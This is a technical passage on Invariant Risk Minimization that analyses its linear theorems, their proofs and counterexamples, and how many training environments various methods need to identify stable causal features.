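The same example shows why parent activation matters. If no environment changes the equation of X₁, the set {X₀} is also invariant, since X₀ influences Y in the same way everywhere. The smallest invariant sets are then {X₀} and {X₁}, which share no variables. Intervening on the parents does not always help, because if the mechanism of Y levels off for large inputs, a large shift in one parent can leave the others with no visible effect.

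Patel checked these predictions in simulated models with eight inputs, three of them parents of Y. The invariance test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets made up of the parents and one non-descendant. In larger models that violated parent activation, the intersection of all accepted sets contained almost no variables.

IRM's condition concerns only averages, so applying Patel's result to IRM would require the activation conditions to hold for averages as well. The result also takes the descendants of Y as fixed, while the IRM paper's definition permits interventions that add arrows. For example, an intervention could replace X₁ with noise and make X₀ a copy of Y. X₀ would then be an effect of Y, and {X₀, X₁} would no longer be invariant.

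### Does every IRM solution recover the causal features?

Fokoué (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Proposition 3.2, if the environments are diverse enough to "span the do-distribution", every solution of the exact objective yields a representation that is a sufficient statistic for the causal features, meaning that it should retain all the relevant information in them.

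The one-sentence proof cites Theorem 1 of the IRM paper, but that paper has no Theorem 1; its first numbered item is the running example. The proof also assumes that invariant conditional distributions are causal mechanisms, which is the point in question. Fokoué makes the same assumption in proving an earlier theorem, calling a feature with an unchanging relation to Y "invariant and hence causal". The example by Kamath and colleagues is a counterexample to this assumption. Each of its two inputs has an unchanging relation to Y, but they cannot both be parents of Y with an unchanged mechanism, because the average label given both inputs varies with θ.

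Whether the invariant predictor is causal depends largely on the diversity condition, which the proposition does not define precisely. If the condition requires the training environments to include an experiment for every possible input, the argument of Theorem A.1 applies and the predictor is causal. If it requires less, the claim can fail, as in the variant where only X₁ changes and the exact objective yields a predictor that relies mostly on X₂.

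Even when the predictor is causal, the representation need not isolate or recover the causes. It may keep a non-descendant such as X₀, which the classifier ignores. It may also keep less information than the parents contain. For example, if Y = A + B + ε, the representation Φ = A + B is feasible and gives the causal predictor, although nobody could recover A and B separately from it.

The proposition is defensible if it is limited to the predictor. Suppose the model has no hidden common causes, and the training environments rule out every predictor that the full set of valid interventions would rule out. Then the exact objective returns the expected value of Y given its causal parents.

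## The linear theorem: statement, proof and what the proof establishes

The exact objective uses only data from the training environments. Its solution works in other environments if the training environments rule out every predictor that would fail there. Arjovsky and colleagues give conditions for this in the linear case in Theorem 9 of the IRM paper. This theorem is easiest to follow after their Theorem 4, which describes all linear invariant predictors.

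### Linear invariant predictors lie on ellipsoids

Suppose that the input X consists of d numbers. A linear representation is then a matrix Φ with d columns, and a linear classifier is a vector w with one weight per feature. Together they predict v·X, where v = Φᵀw. Let ∇Rᵉ(v) be the gradient of the risk, which collects its derivatives with respect to the weights in v. Theorem 4 assumes that every Rᵉ is convex and differentiable, as it is for the squared and logistic losses. The vector v is then an invariant predictor across a set of environments if and only if

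v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0, for every environment e in the set.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the weights in v grow by the same factor. The condition therefore means that rescaling the whole predictor cannot lower the risk in any environment. IRMv1 penalizes the square of this rate.

The proof uses the null space of Φ, the set of vectors that Φ maps to zero. If Φx = 0, then x·v = x·Φᵀw = (Φx)·w = 0, so every v that a classifier can produce on top of Φ is orthogonal to the null space. Conversely, a classifier can produce every vector orthogonal to the null space, because the two subspaces have the same dimension.

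1. Suppose that w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is Φ∇Rᵉ(v), and it must be zero. Each gradient therefore lies in the null space, and v is orthogonal to it.
2. Conversely, suppose that v is orthogonal to all the gradients. Choose a Φ whose null space is the span of the gradients, meaning all their linear combinations. Since v is orthogonal to this null space, v = Φᵀw for some w. Also, Φ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment, and by convexity this makes w optimal in each.

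Under the squared loss, the condition is the quadratic equation vᵀE[XXᵀ]v = v·E[XY]. If E[XXᵀ] is invertible, the solutions for each environment form an ellipsoid that passes through 0 and that environment's least-squares solution, with its center halfway between them. The invariant predictors are the points that lie on every environment's ellipsoid. The risk of an invariant predictor in each environment is E[Y²] − E[(v·X)²], so the zero predictor always has the highest risk among them.

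In the running example, with v = (v₁, v₂), the equation is

(v₁ + v₂)² − (v₁ + v₂) + v₂² − v₂ + v₂²/σ² = 0.

Only the last term depends on the environment. Subtracting the equation for σ² = 20 from the one for σ² = 10 leaves v₂²/20 = 0, so v₂ = 0, and then v₁ is either 0 or 1. Geometrically, the ellipse for σ² = 10 lies inside the ellipse for σ² = 20 and touches it at two points. These are the predictors 0 and X₁, the same two as in the earlier search over representations.

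The point halfway between them, 0.5X₁, is on neither ellipse. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common points can form several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The problem therefore remains non-convex even for linear predictors.

### One predictor, several ranks

The proof of Theorem 4 also shows that a matrix Φ can produce a given invariant predictor v exactly when its null space is orthogonal to v and contains every gradient ∇Rᵉ(v). The rank of Φ, its number of linearly independent features, equals d minus the dimension of its null space. If the gradients span k dimensions and v is nonzero, the null space can have any dimension from k to d − 1. So v has a feasible representation of every rank from 1 to d − k.

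For example, let Y = A + B + ε, where A, B and ε are independent, and let X₂ = Y + η. The predictor A + B has error ε, which correlates with X₂ but not with A or B. Every gradient therefore points along the X₂ axis, so the null space of Φ must contain this axis. If it contains nothing else, Φ keeps A and B and has rank 2. It may also contain the direction in which A rises as much as B falls, in which case Φ keeps only the sum A + B and has rank 1. Rank 3 is impossible because Φ would have to keep X₂.

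A rank-1 representation is always possible, with v itself as the single feature and w = 1. Kamath and colleagues prove the same for nonlinear representations, where linear classifiers on any number of features yield exactly the same invariant predictors as a single scalar weight. Restricting a search to one feature therefore excludes no invariant predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues still call the existence of high-rank representations key to generalization, even if the search covers only rank 1. By Theorem 9, higher-rank representations need fewer training environments to generalize, and Arjovsky and colleagues add that they destroy less information about the learning problem.

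### The setting of Theorem 9

Theorem 9 assumes that in every environment

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ is a vector of c stable features, γ contains their fixed weights, and ε is noise with mean 0 that is independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains environment-dependent features, which may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε in any way. A learner observes neither Z₁ nor Z₂, only X, which the fixed matrix S mixes from them. However, a matrix S̃ must exist that recovers the stable features, so that S̃X = Z₁. It follows that

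Y = v\*·X + ε, with v\* = S̃ᵀγ.

The vector v\* is the predictor that IRM should find. In the running example, S is the identity and v\* = (1, 0). If the data contained only the sum and the difference of X₁ and X₂, v\* would be (½, ½).

Unlike the identification results for ICP, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or environments produced by particular interventions. It does require the true relation to be linear. Arjovsky contrasts this requirement with ordinary learning theory, which bounds the gap between training and test error whether or not the model class contains the true relation.

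Arjovsky's thesis names two requirements for generalizing from the training environments to all environments. An invariance must exist, and the training environments must be diverse enough to reveal it. The equations above provide the invariance. The diversity requirement is linear general position. Training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every nonzero vector x,

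dim span{E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], over the training environments} > d − r.

Each environment contributes one vector to the set, E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], with expectations taken in that environment. Let x = v − v\*, the difference between a predictor v and the correct one. Since Y = v\*·X + ε, the vector is half the gradient of the environment's squared-error risk at v. The condition therefore requires the gradients from the training environments to span more than d − r dimensions at every wrong predictor. A larger r makes this easier to satisfy and lowers the number of environments required.

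Linear general position involves only averages of products, so it does not restrict the range of the data. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that linear combinations of variables that are uniform on a bounded interval can have any positive definite covariance matrix. Training data from a bounded region can therefore satisfy the condition, while the features in a new environment take values far outside that region. Extrapolation to those values is possible because the relation between Z₁ and Y is linear everywhere.

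### Statement and proof

Let Φ be a d × d matrix of rank r > 0, and let the training environments lie in linear general position of degree r. Theorem 9 states that

ΦE[XXᵀ]Φᵀw = ΦE[XY]

holds in every training environment if and only if Φ elicits the invariant predictor Φᵀw across all environments. The displayed equations are the normal equations, which hold exactly when w is the least-squares optimum on top of Φ.

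One direction is immediate because the training environments are a subset of all environments. For the other direction, suppose the normal equations hold in every training environment, and let v = Φᵀw.

1. Substitute Y = v\*·X + ε into the right-hand side. It becomes Φ(E[XXᵀ]v\* + E[Xε]).
2. Move everything to the left. Each training environment now gives an equation Φqₑ = 0, where qₑ = E[XXᵀ](v − v\*) − E[Xε]. All the vectors qₑ therefore lie in the null space of Φ.
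3. Since Φ has rank r, its null space has dimension d − r.
4. Suppose that v differs from v\*. Linear general position, applied to x = v − v\*, then says that the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions. They cannot fit into the null space, which is a contradiction.

Therefore Φᵀw = S̃ᵀγ. The proof combines the null-space condition of Theorem 4 with a dimension count. At a wrong predictor, the gradients span too many dimensions for any representation of rank r to map them all to zero.

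The theorem's wording is inconsistent with the definition of linear general position. The definition requires more than d − r + d/r environments, but the theorem requires only "at least" this many. The two differ only if r divides d. When r = d, for instance, the number is 1, so "at least" would seem to allow a single training environment. In the running example with σ² = 10 alone, however, the identity representation is feasible and gives the ERM solution, which relies on X₂. This does not invalidate the proof, which uses only the condition on dimensions. That condition fails here because the single vector qₑ is zero at the ERM solution. The strict inequality in the definition is therefore the one to use.

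### What the assumptions about the noise contribute

The four steps never use the independence of Z₁ and ε. That assumption instead makes v\* itself invariant. At v\* the gradient is −2E[Xε], and v\*·E[Xε] = E[(γ·Z₁)ε] = 0, so v\* satisfies the condition of Theorem 4 in every environment. If a hidden common cause made γ·Z₁ and ε correlated, the proof would still exclude every other predictor with a representation of rank r, but the assumptions would no longer guarantee that v\* is feasible. There might be no feasible representation of rank r.

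The linear condition holds whenever γ·Z₁ and ε are uncorrelated. The stronger assumption of independence implies that E[Y | v\*·X] = v\*·X in every environment, so v\* remains invariant even when the classifier may be any function.

The proof of Theorem 9 fails for Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example because the example lacks linear general position of degree 1. The environments differ only in the error rate of X₂, and the predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ satisfies v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 at every such rate. IRMv1 approaches this predictor in their example, and it does worse than ERM in the test environment. Adding more environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, would not exclude it. Kamath and colleagues note that the example falls outside the theorem because random sign errors are not independent additive noise. That is true of the setting as stated, but the proof does not require independence.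 If X₁ has an error rate of 10%, the remainder Y − 0.8X₁ is uncorrelated with X₁, and the four steps need nothing more from the noise.

### The proof fixes the predictor but not the representation

The proof establishes that v = v\*, but this does not imply the theorem's further claim that Φ elicits this predictor across all environments. By the definition of an invariant predictor, that claim requires w to be optimal on top of the same Φ in every environment, including new ones.

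A counterexample needs only two inputs. Let S be the identity, so X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂, and let Y = X₁ + ε, where X₁ and ε both have variance 10. In the two training environments, X₂ is noise independent of everything else, with variance 1 in one and 2 in the other. Let Φ be the identity, which has rank 2, so d − r + d/r = 1 and two environments are enough. Linear general position of degree 2 then requires only that, for every nonzero x, the vector E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] is nonzero in at least one environment. Because E[Xε] = 0, the two vectors are (10x₁, x₂) and (10x₁, 2x₂), so the requirement holds.

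Since X₂ carries no information in training, the best weights are (1, 0) in both environments. The identity is therefore feasible, and the predictor is X₁, as the proof promises. Now consider a third environment in which X₂ = Y + η, as in the running example with σ² = 10:

| Environment | E[X₂ε] | Best w on Φ = identity | Risk of w = (1, 0) | Lowest risk on the same Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ is noise with variance 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
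| X₂ is noise with variance 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| X₂ = Y + η | 10 | (0.091, 0.909) | 10 | 0.909 |

When Φ is the identity, w = (1, 0) is far from optimal in the third environment, so Φ does not elicit an invariant predictor across all three environments. The predictor X₁ is still invariant across them, because a different representation, which drops X₂, elicits it. Theorem 9 is therefore correct if its conclusion refers to the predictor, but not if it refers to Φ.

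The difference matters only if w changes, as when someone treats Φ as a set of safe features and refits the classifier in a new environment. Refitting in the third environment would put a weight of 0.909 on X₂, and the refitted classifier would fail as soon as the mechanism of X₂ changed again.

Theorem 4 shows what it would take to fix the representation as well. A matrix Φ that carries v\* is feasible in an environment exactly when its null space contains the gradient there, which is a multiple of E[Xε]. To be feasible in all environments, Φ must remove every direction in which X can be correlated with the noise in Y. Feasibility in the training environments guarantees this only if their vectors E[Xε] span all these directions. If Z₂ can be correlated with ε in any direction, this takes at least as many training environments as Z₂ has components. In the running example, Z₂ has one component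 and is correlated with ε in both environments, so any feasible linear Φ that carries the predictor X₁ has to drop X₂. In the counterexample, the correlation is zero in training, so Φ does not have to drop X₂.

The same gap appears when Φ only selects variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* observes that IRM's condition then requires equal least-squares coefficients in all environments. The set {X₁, X₂} meets this requirement in the two training environments of the counterexample. X₂ appears harmless only in those environments, whereas the additional variables in Patel's invariant sets are harmless in every environment because none of them is an effect of Y.

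At rank 1 the gap disappears, because the single feature is a multiple of the predictor. Ahuja and colleagues restate the theorem for this case in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. Under linear general position of degree 1, a nonzero vector Φ satisfies ΦᵀE[XXᵀ]Φ = ΦᵀE[XY] in every training environment if and only if Φ = v\*. The feature is then γ·Z₁, and a weight of 1 on it is optimal in every environment.

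They also prove an approximate version. If the weighted average over environments of the squared gradient with respect to a scalar classifier is at most some δ < 1, then the squared distance between Φ and v\* is also at most δ. This requires a stronger, quantitative form of linear general position. It also requires a lower bound on the length of Φ, because representations close to 0 have small gradients without being close to v\*.

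### Rank and the exact objective

Theorem 9 concerns feasible representations of rank r but does not establish that any exist. The two environments of the running example lie in linear general position of degree 2 because their least-squares solutions differ. The theorem therefore implies that every feasible Φ of rank 2 gives the predictor X₁. This is only vacuously true, since the earlier search over representations showed that no such Φ exists.

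In the setting of the theorem, the representation Φ = S̃ is always feasible. It recovers the c stable features and has rank c. Higher ranks are possible only if the environments leave some direction of Z₂ uncorrelated with the noise, as in the counterexample. Needing fewer environments at high rank is therefore mainly useful when there are many stable features.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* objects that Arjovsky and colleagues never connect the rank of Φ to the exact objective. Their theory therefore motivates the objective but doesn't guarantee anything about its solution. The objective minimizes the summed risk over all feasible pairs, whatever the rank of Φ, and every invariant predictor can be written using a Φ of rank 1.

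A small example confirms that this can go wrong. Let X₁ and ε be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and let Y = X₁ + ε. In one training environment, X₂ = Y − X₁ + η, where η has variance 1. In the other, X₂ = Y − 2X₁ + η, where η has variance 2. The least-squares solutions are (1, ½) and (4/3, 1/3). They differ, so the environments again lie in linear general position of degree 2. The two ellipses meet at four points:

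| Invariant predictor | Risk in the first environment | Risk in the second environment | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ⅓X₁ − ⅙X₂ | 1.83 | 1.67 | 3.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The exact objective selects X₁ + ½X₂. If an intervention sets X₂ to 1,000, that predictor's risk rises to about 250,000, while the risk of X₁ stays at 1. This does not contradict Theorem 9, because the three nonzero predictors have feasible representations of rank 1 only, and the theorem needs more than two environments to cover that rank.

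A high rank does not by itself show that a solution is correct, either. For a classification problem with too few environments, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a feasible Φ that keeps all the stable features and adds a combination of environment-dependent ones. This Φ has a higher rank and a lower training risk than the correct representation.

The objection does not apply to linear general position of degree 1. This degree requires more than 2d − 1 environments and implies every other degree, because the gradients at every wrong predictor must span all d dimensions. Every feasible nonzero Φ then gives the predictor v\*, whatever its rank, while Φ = 0 gives the zero predictor. As long as γ·Z₁ is not always zero in training, v\* has a lower summed risk than the zero predictor. Since v\* is always feasible at rank 1, the exact objective then returns it. The guarantee is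 therefore complete with enough environments for degree 1, but not with the smaller numbers that the theorem gives for higher ranks.

In their paper on the information bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues state the theorem in nearly this form. They assume a nonzero Φ and more than 2d training environments in linear general position, and conclude that every solution of the exact objective has the lowest possible worst-case risk. This conclusion concerns only the predictor, so the counterexample about representations does not affect it. The error of v\* is ε in every environment, so its risk never exceeds the largest variance ε may have. No predictor can have a lower worst-case risk if, in some environment, ε has that variance and is independent of X.

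## How many environments are needed in the linear case

Theorem 9 requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. Suppose there are c stable and q environment-dependent features, and X mixes them without losing any, so d = c + q. A representation that keeps exactly the stable features has rank c, so the theorem requires more than q + 1 + q/c environments.

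| Stable features c | Environment-dependent features q | Rank r | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,101 | 1,102 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 39 | 40 |

The last column is the smallest whole number greater than the value in the fourth column, because the definition of linear general position uses a strict inequality. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the expression for r = c as q + q/c, which omits the 1.

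The same paper objects that for images, where d is the number of pixels, the theorem requires a number of environments on the order of d. The formula does imply this, but the linear setting allows a simple fix. If X has more coordinates than there are features, it lies in the same (c + q)-dimensional subspace in every environment, so one can project onto that subspace before training without losing information. The dependence on q remains, and few datasets include a thousand environments, such as hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call the theorem pessimistic and expect two environments to be enough in many problems.

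### Why unrelated environments satisfy the condition

Linear general position requires both enough environments and gradients of the training risks that span more than d − r dimensions at every wrong predictor. Theorem 10 in the IRM paper shows that, for any fixed values of the vectors E[Xε] in the training environments, the matrices E[XXᵀ] for which the gradient condition fails form a set of measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from a distribution with a density would therefore satisfy the condition with probability 1.

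The proof is a dimension count. Let m be the number of environments. For each nonzero x, the m vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one per environment, are the rows of an m × d matrix G(x). The condition fails if G(x) has rank d − r or less for some nonzero x.

1. Since x has d components, the matrices G(x) form a set of dimension at most d.
2. In an m × d matrix of rank k, k rows can be arbitrary, and each of the other m − k rows must lie in their span, which imposes d − k equations per row. For k = d − r, that makes r(m − d + r) equations. Lower ranks impose more.
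3. A set of dimension d generally contains no point that satisfies more than d independent equations, just as two lines in space generally miss each other. So G(x) never has such a low rank if r(m − d + r) > d, which is the same as m > d − r + d/r.

The term d/r is needed because the vectors must span enough dimensions at every x. At a single x, d − r + 1 vectors could be enough, but the d components of x could be chosen so that those vectors span too few dimensions.

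Arjovsky and colleagues use Thom's transversality theorem to justify the word "generally" in the third step. The theorem applies if small changes to the matrices E[XXᵀ] can move G(x) in any direction. They can, because for any nonzero x and any vector C there is a symmetric matrix D with Dx = C.

### A count for the exact objective

The earlier objection was that the exact objective never fixes the rank of Φ. Theorem 10 doesn't resolve this, but applying the same kind of count to Theorem 4 does. Its condition for an invariant predictor, v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0, gives one equation per environment in d unknowns. The predictors 0 and v\* always satisfy it. At any other v, changing an environment's E[XXᵀ] changes the left-hand side, so for almost every choice of these matrices, d + 1 environments leave no other solution. The exact objective then returns v\*, since the zero predictor has a higher risk. In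 20 dimensions this takes 21 environments, about half of the 40 that degree 1 requires.

In the two-environment example with four invariant predictors, X₁ and ε have variance 1, and the exact objective wrongly selected X₁ + ½X₂. Adding a third environment in which X₂ = Y + η, where η also has variance 1, leaves only 0 and X₁ as invariant predictors. An invariant predictor v·X must satisfy E[(v·X)²] = E[(v·X)Y] in every environment. In the third environment, the two sides are 2.75 and 2 for X₁ + ½X₂, and 0.083 and 0 for ⅓X₁ − ⅙X₂.

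With fewer than d unrelated environments, the solutions near v\* form a curve or a larger surface, and some of them generally have lower summed risk than v\*. For c = q = 10, Theorem 9 guarantees that with 13 environments a feasible representation of rank 10 gives v\*. But the exact objective will generally select a different predictor with lower summed risk, whose representations all have rank below 10.

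### Environments with structure

Real environments are rarely unrelated in this sense. Often only one or two mechanisms change between them, so their matrices E[XXᵀ] lie in a lower-dimensional subset of all possible matrices, and a set of measure zero can contain that entire subset.

This happens in the running example. With v\* = (1, 0), the vector for an environment with noise level σ² is

qₑ(x) = σ²(x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + (0, x₂).

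At x = (−1, 0), the vector equals −σ²(1, 2). Its direction is the same for every σ², so the vectors span only one dimension, but degree 1 requires two. The table lists 4 environments as the requirement when c = q = 1, but in this example no number of noise levels would satisfy the theorem's condition.

Yet two environments are enough. The point x = (−1, 0) corresponds to the zero predictor, v = 0, which is always feasible but is excluded by minimizing the outer risk. The condition also fails at every other wrong multiple of X₁, since qₑ(x) = σ²(t, t − 1) at x = (t, 0), but those predictors are infeasible. Linear general position is stricter than necessary here because it requires the gradients at a wrong predictor to span many dimensions, when a single gradient that is not orthogonal to v is enough to make v infeasible.

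Satisfying the condition with degree 1 requires environments that differ in more ways. If each environment had its own variances for X₁, ε and η and its own coefficient γ in X₂ = γY + η, almost any four environments would satisfy it.

Structure can reduce the count much further in high dimensions. Let X₁ have c independent components with variance σ², let Y = γ·X₁ + ε, where ε has variance σ², and let X₂ = βY + η have q components, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. (Here γ and β are fixed vectors.) Every term except η scales with σ², so for v = (v₁, v₂) the invariance condition has the form

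σ²K(v) + |v₂|² = 0,

where K(v) does not depend on the environment. If this holds at two values of σ², both K(v) and |v₂|² must be zero, so v₂ = 0. What remains is v₁·(v₁ − γ) = 0, which describes a sphere through 0 and γ. Its points are predictors that use X₁ only in part, and v₁ = γ has the lowest risk among them. Two environments are therefore enough for the exact objective, even with 1,000 environment-dependent features.

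For some structures, no number of environments is enough. In the variant where only the variance of X₁ changes, the exact objective selects the regression on both variables even with a thousand environments.

### The simulation in the IRM paper

The simulation in which Arjovsky and colleagues found IRMv1 more accurate than ERM and ICP used a larger version of the running example, with ten dimensions each for X₁ and X₂. Its three training environments were e = 0.2, 2 and 5, and three choices with two options each gave the eight setups:

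- The learner saw the features themselves or a version scrambled by an orthogonal matrix.
- The hidden variable was present or absent.
- The noise in Y had variance e² and the noise in X₂ had variance 1, or the reverse.

In most cases, IRMv1's errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the variables as causes. As a result, its weights on X₂ were close to the correct value of zero, but its weights on X₁ were far from correct.

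Three environments is well below the 13 or 40 that the theorem requires in 20 dimensions. However, results for IRMv1 are only indirect evidence about the exact objective, and the simulation also used the environment e = 5 to choose the penalty weight. The structure of the data probably explains much of the success. When there is no hidden variable and the noise in Y has variance e², the setups follow the pattern in which two environments are enough at any dimension. Scrambling does not affect this argument, because a linear predictor can undo it.

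### A threshold for Gaussian classification

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives both a lower and an upper bound on the number of environments needed for a classification model. The label Y is 1 or −1, with fixed probabilities. Given Y, the c stable features Z₁ are Gaussian with mean Yμ and the same variance in every environment. The q environment-dependent features Z₂ are Gaussian with mean Yμₑ and variance σₑ² in environment e. The input X is an invertible linear function of all these features.

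According to Theorem 5.1 of the paper, the threshold is q:

- With more than q training environments, and under conditions meant to exclude only degenerate cases, every feasible linear Φ with a nonzero classifier ignores Z₂.
- With q or fewer, and linearly independent means μₑ, some feasible linear Φ uses Z₂ and has a lower training risk than the best predictor based on Z₁.

The exact objective would therefore succeed if and only if there are more than q environments. For c = 10 and q = 1,000, it would need 1,001 environments instead of 1,102, though the two figures apply to different models.

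The lower bound comes from counting equations. A single feature p·Z₂, where p is a unit vector, has mean ±p·μₑ and variance σₑ², so the best weight on it for predicting the log-odds of the label is 2p·μₑ/σₑ². For this weight to be equal in all environments, p must satisfy one linear equation per environment, with q unknowns. If the means are linearly independent, a solution exists for up to q environments.

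For example, let Z₁ be a single feature with mean Y, and let Z₂ consist of two features, U and V. All variances are 1 and both labels are equally common. When Y = 1, (U, V) has mean (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other. U is informative only in the first environment and V only in the second, but (U + V)/√2 has mean √2 in both, so it is equally predictive in both and is a feasible representation.

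| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy when the mean is (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 84% | 84% |
| (U + V)/√2 | 92% | 8% |
| Z₁ and (U + V)/√2 | 96% | 28% |

The exact objective selects the predictor in the last row. In the environment with mean (−2, 0), the best weight on (U + V)/√2 has the opposite sign. If that environment is added to the training set, only the trivial combination of U and V has the same mean in all three environments, so every feasible representation with a nonzero classifier must drop both features.

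In this example the variances are equal, and three environments, or q + 1, are enough. If the variances differ, q + 1 can be too few. Let Z₂ be a single feature, with mean Y and variance 1 in one training environment and mean 2Y and variance 3 in the other. Z₁ is as before. Now consider the feature

(1 + √2)Z₁ + Z₂.

When Y = 1, the feature's mean is 3.41 in one environment and 4.41 in the other, and its variance is 6.83 and 8.83. The variance is twice the mean in both environments, so the best weight is 1 in both. The feature is therefore feasible, even though there are two environments and q is only 1. Its accuracy is 90% and 93%, compared with 84% for Z₁, so minimizing the exact objective selects it over Z₁. If the mean of Z₂ changes to −5Y, with variance 1, the feature's accuracy falls to 16%. Slightly different means and variances would change the coefficient 1 + √2 only a little, so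 this isn't a rare coincidence.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 excludes such cases with a condition on the variances, which the paper describes as lax. The condition requires a certain ratio, computed by writing one environment's mean as a combination of the others, to differ between at least two environments. With exactly q + 1 environments in general position, however, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which gives the same ratio for every environment (−1 for both in the example), so the condition never holds. If the variances are equal, the conclusion still holds because a feasible Φ must ignore every difference between the means, and these differences span all of Z₂. If the variances are unequal, one more environment is enough in general, so the threshold rises from q + 1 environments to at most q + 2.

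The paper also reports an experiment with c = 3 and q = 6. The stable features alone allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the environment-dependent features allowed 99.8% as long as their means kept their signs. With up to six training environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed when the means of Z₂ changed sign. With seven or more, it did much better under this reversal. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

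### Fewer environments under stronger assumptions

The slides for *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* describe more than q environments as unachievable in practice, and suggest that under suitable assumptions the order of √q or even log q might be enough. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove that in a variant of the Gaussian model, ERM and IRM both fail if the number of environments grows more slowly than q. Their own algorithm, which repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments, succeeds with high probability using on the order of log q environments. So the linear requirement is a limitation of IRM's condition in this model, and other methods can learn more from the same environments.

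*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) presents two algorithms that look directly for the subspace of stable features. ISR-Mean needs a number of environments proportional to q, and ISR-Cov needs only a constant number. In the Gaussian model, the mean of Z₁ among cases with Y = 1 is the same in every environment, while the mean of Z₂ changes. Any direction in which the class mean changes therefore involves Z₂, and q + 1 environments can reveal all q such directions. Covariances can reveal all of them from two environments if σₑ² differs between the two, because the difference between the class covariances is then zero for the stable features and nonzero in every direction of Z₂. The variances of 1 and 3 that made IRM fail above would be enough to identify Z₂.

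Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extend the approach to k classes, where about q/k + 1 environments are enough. Each class has its own mean, so each additional environment can reveal k new directions instead of one. Their regression version needs q + 1 environments.

In exchange, these methods assume that the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which IRM does not require. In the running example, this assumption holds for X₂ but not for X₁, so comparing covariances given Y would discard X₁ and keep X₂.

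### Matching the whole distribution of Y

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) return to identifiability in regression in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. In their model, Y is a linear function of stable features plus noise, and environments differ only in the coefficients with which Y enters the environment-dependent features. They require the whole distribution of Y given the selected features to be invariant. Apart from degenerate cases, the stable subspace is identifiable if the differences between the coefficient vectors span all q dimensions, which takes at least q + 1 environments. They note that this spanning condition is sufficient but not necessary.

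IRM's weaker condition can need one more environment in this model. Let X₁, ε and η have variance 1, and let X₂ = γY + η with γ = 1 in one environment and γ = 2 in the other. The predictor ½(X₂ − X₁) is invariant in IRM's sense because it satisfies E[(v·X)²] = E[(v·X)Y] in both environments, with both sides equal to 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Its risks are 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, the same as for X₁, so the exact objective has the same value for both predictors. The variance of Y given the predictor differs between the environments, so the criterion of Zhou and colleagues rules it out. A third value of γ rules it out for IRM too, because for any v that uses X₂, the invariance condition is a quadratic equation in γ, which at most two values can satisfy.

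The table below gives each count for two problem sizes, both with c = 10. The third row is the count derived from Theorem 4 for environments with unrelated second-moment matrices.

| Result | Environments | q = 10 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 9 at rank 1 | more than 2d − 1 | 40 | 2,020 |
| Theorem 9 at rank c | more than q + 1 + q/c | 13 | 1,102 |
| Exact objective, unrelated environments | d + 1 | 21 | 1,011 |
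| Gaussian classification, equal variances | q + 1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| Gaussian classification, unequal variances | up to q + 2 | 12 | 1,002 |
| Zhou and colleagues, full-rank condition | at least q + 1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| Wang and Balasubramaniam, 10 classes | q/10 + 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Running example with c + q features | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Which environment comes next

The last row suggests that the kind of difference between environments matters more than their number. Zhou and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their theory and from simulations with 20 features, four of them stable. They used four environments by default, although the full-rank condition would require 17. When they raised a measure of the difference between environments from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of stable features they correctly identified rose from 20% to 100%. The features were individual input variables, so there were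 fewer candidates to rule out than if they could have been arbitrary combinations of inputs.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give three small examples in which two sets of variables are invariant across two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third environment is added. Their method assigns a probability to each set, so users can see the ambiguity. With 200 samples per environment, the probability was split between two sets after two environments and concentrated on the correct one after the third.

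The extra set does not always harm a predictor trained with the exact objective:

- In one example, Y is caused by X₁ and X₂, but the distribution of X₂ is the same in the first two environments, so {X₁} is invariant as well. The exact objective already selects both variables, because they predict better together.
- In another, X₂ depends only on X₁ in the first two environments. The set {X₁, X₂} is invariant, but X₂ gets a coefficient of 0 once X₁ is known.
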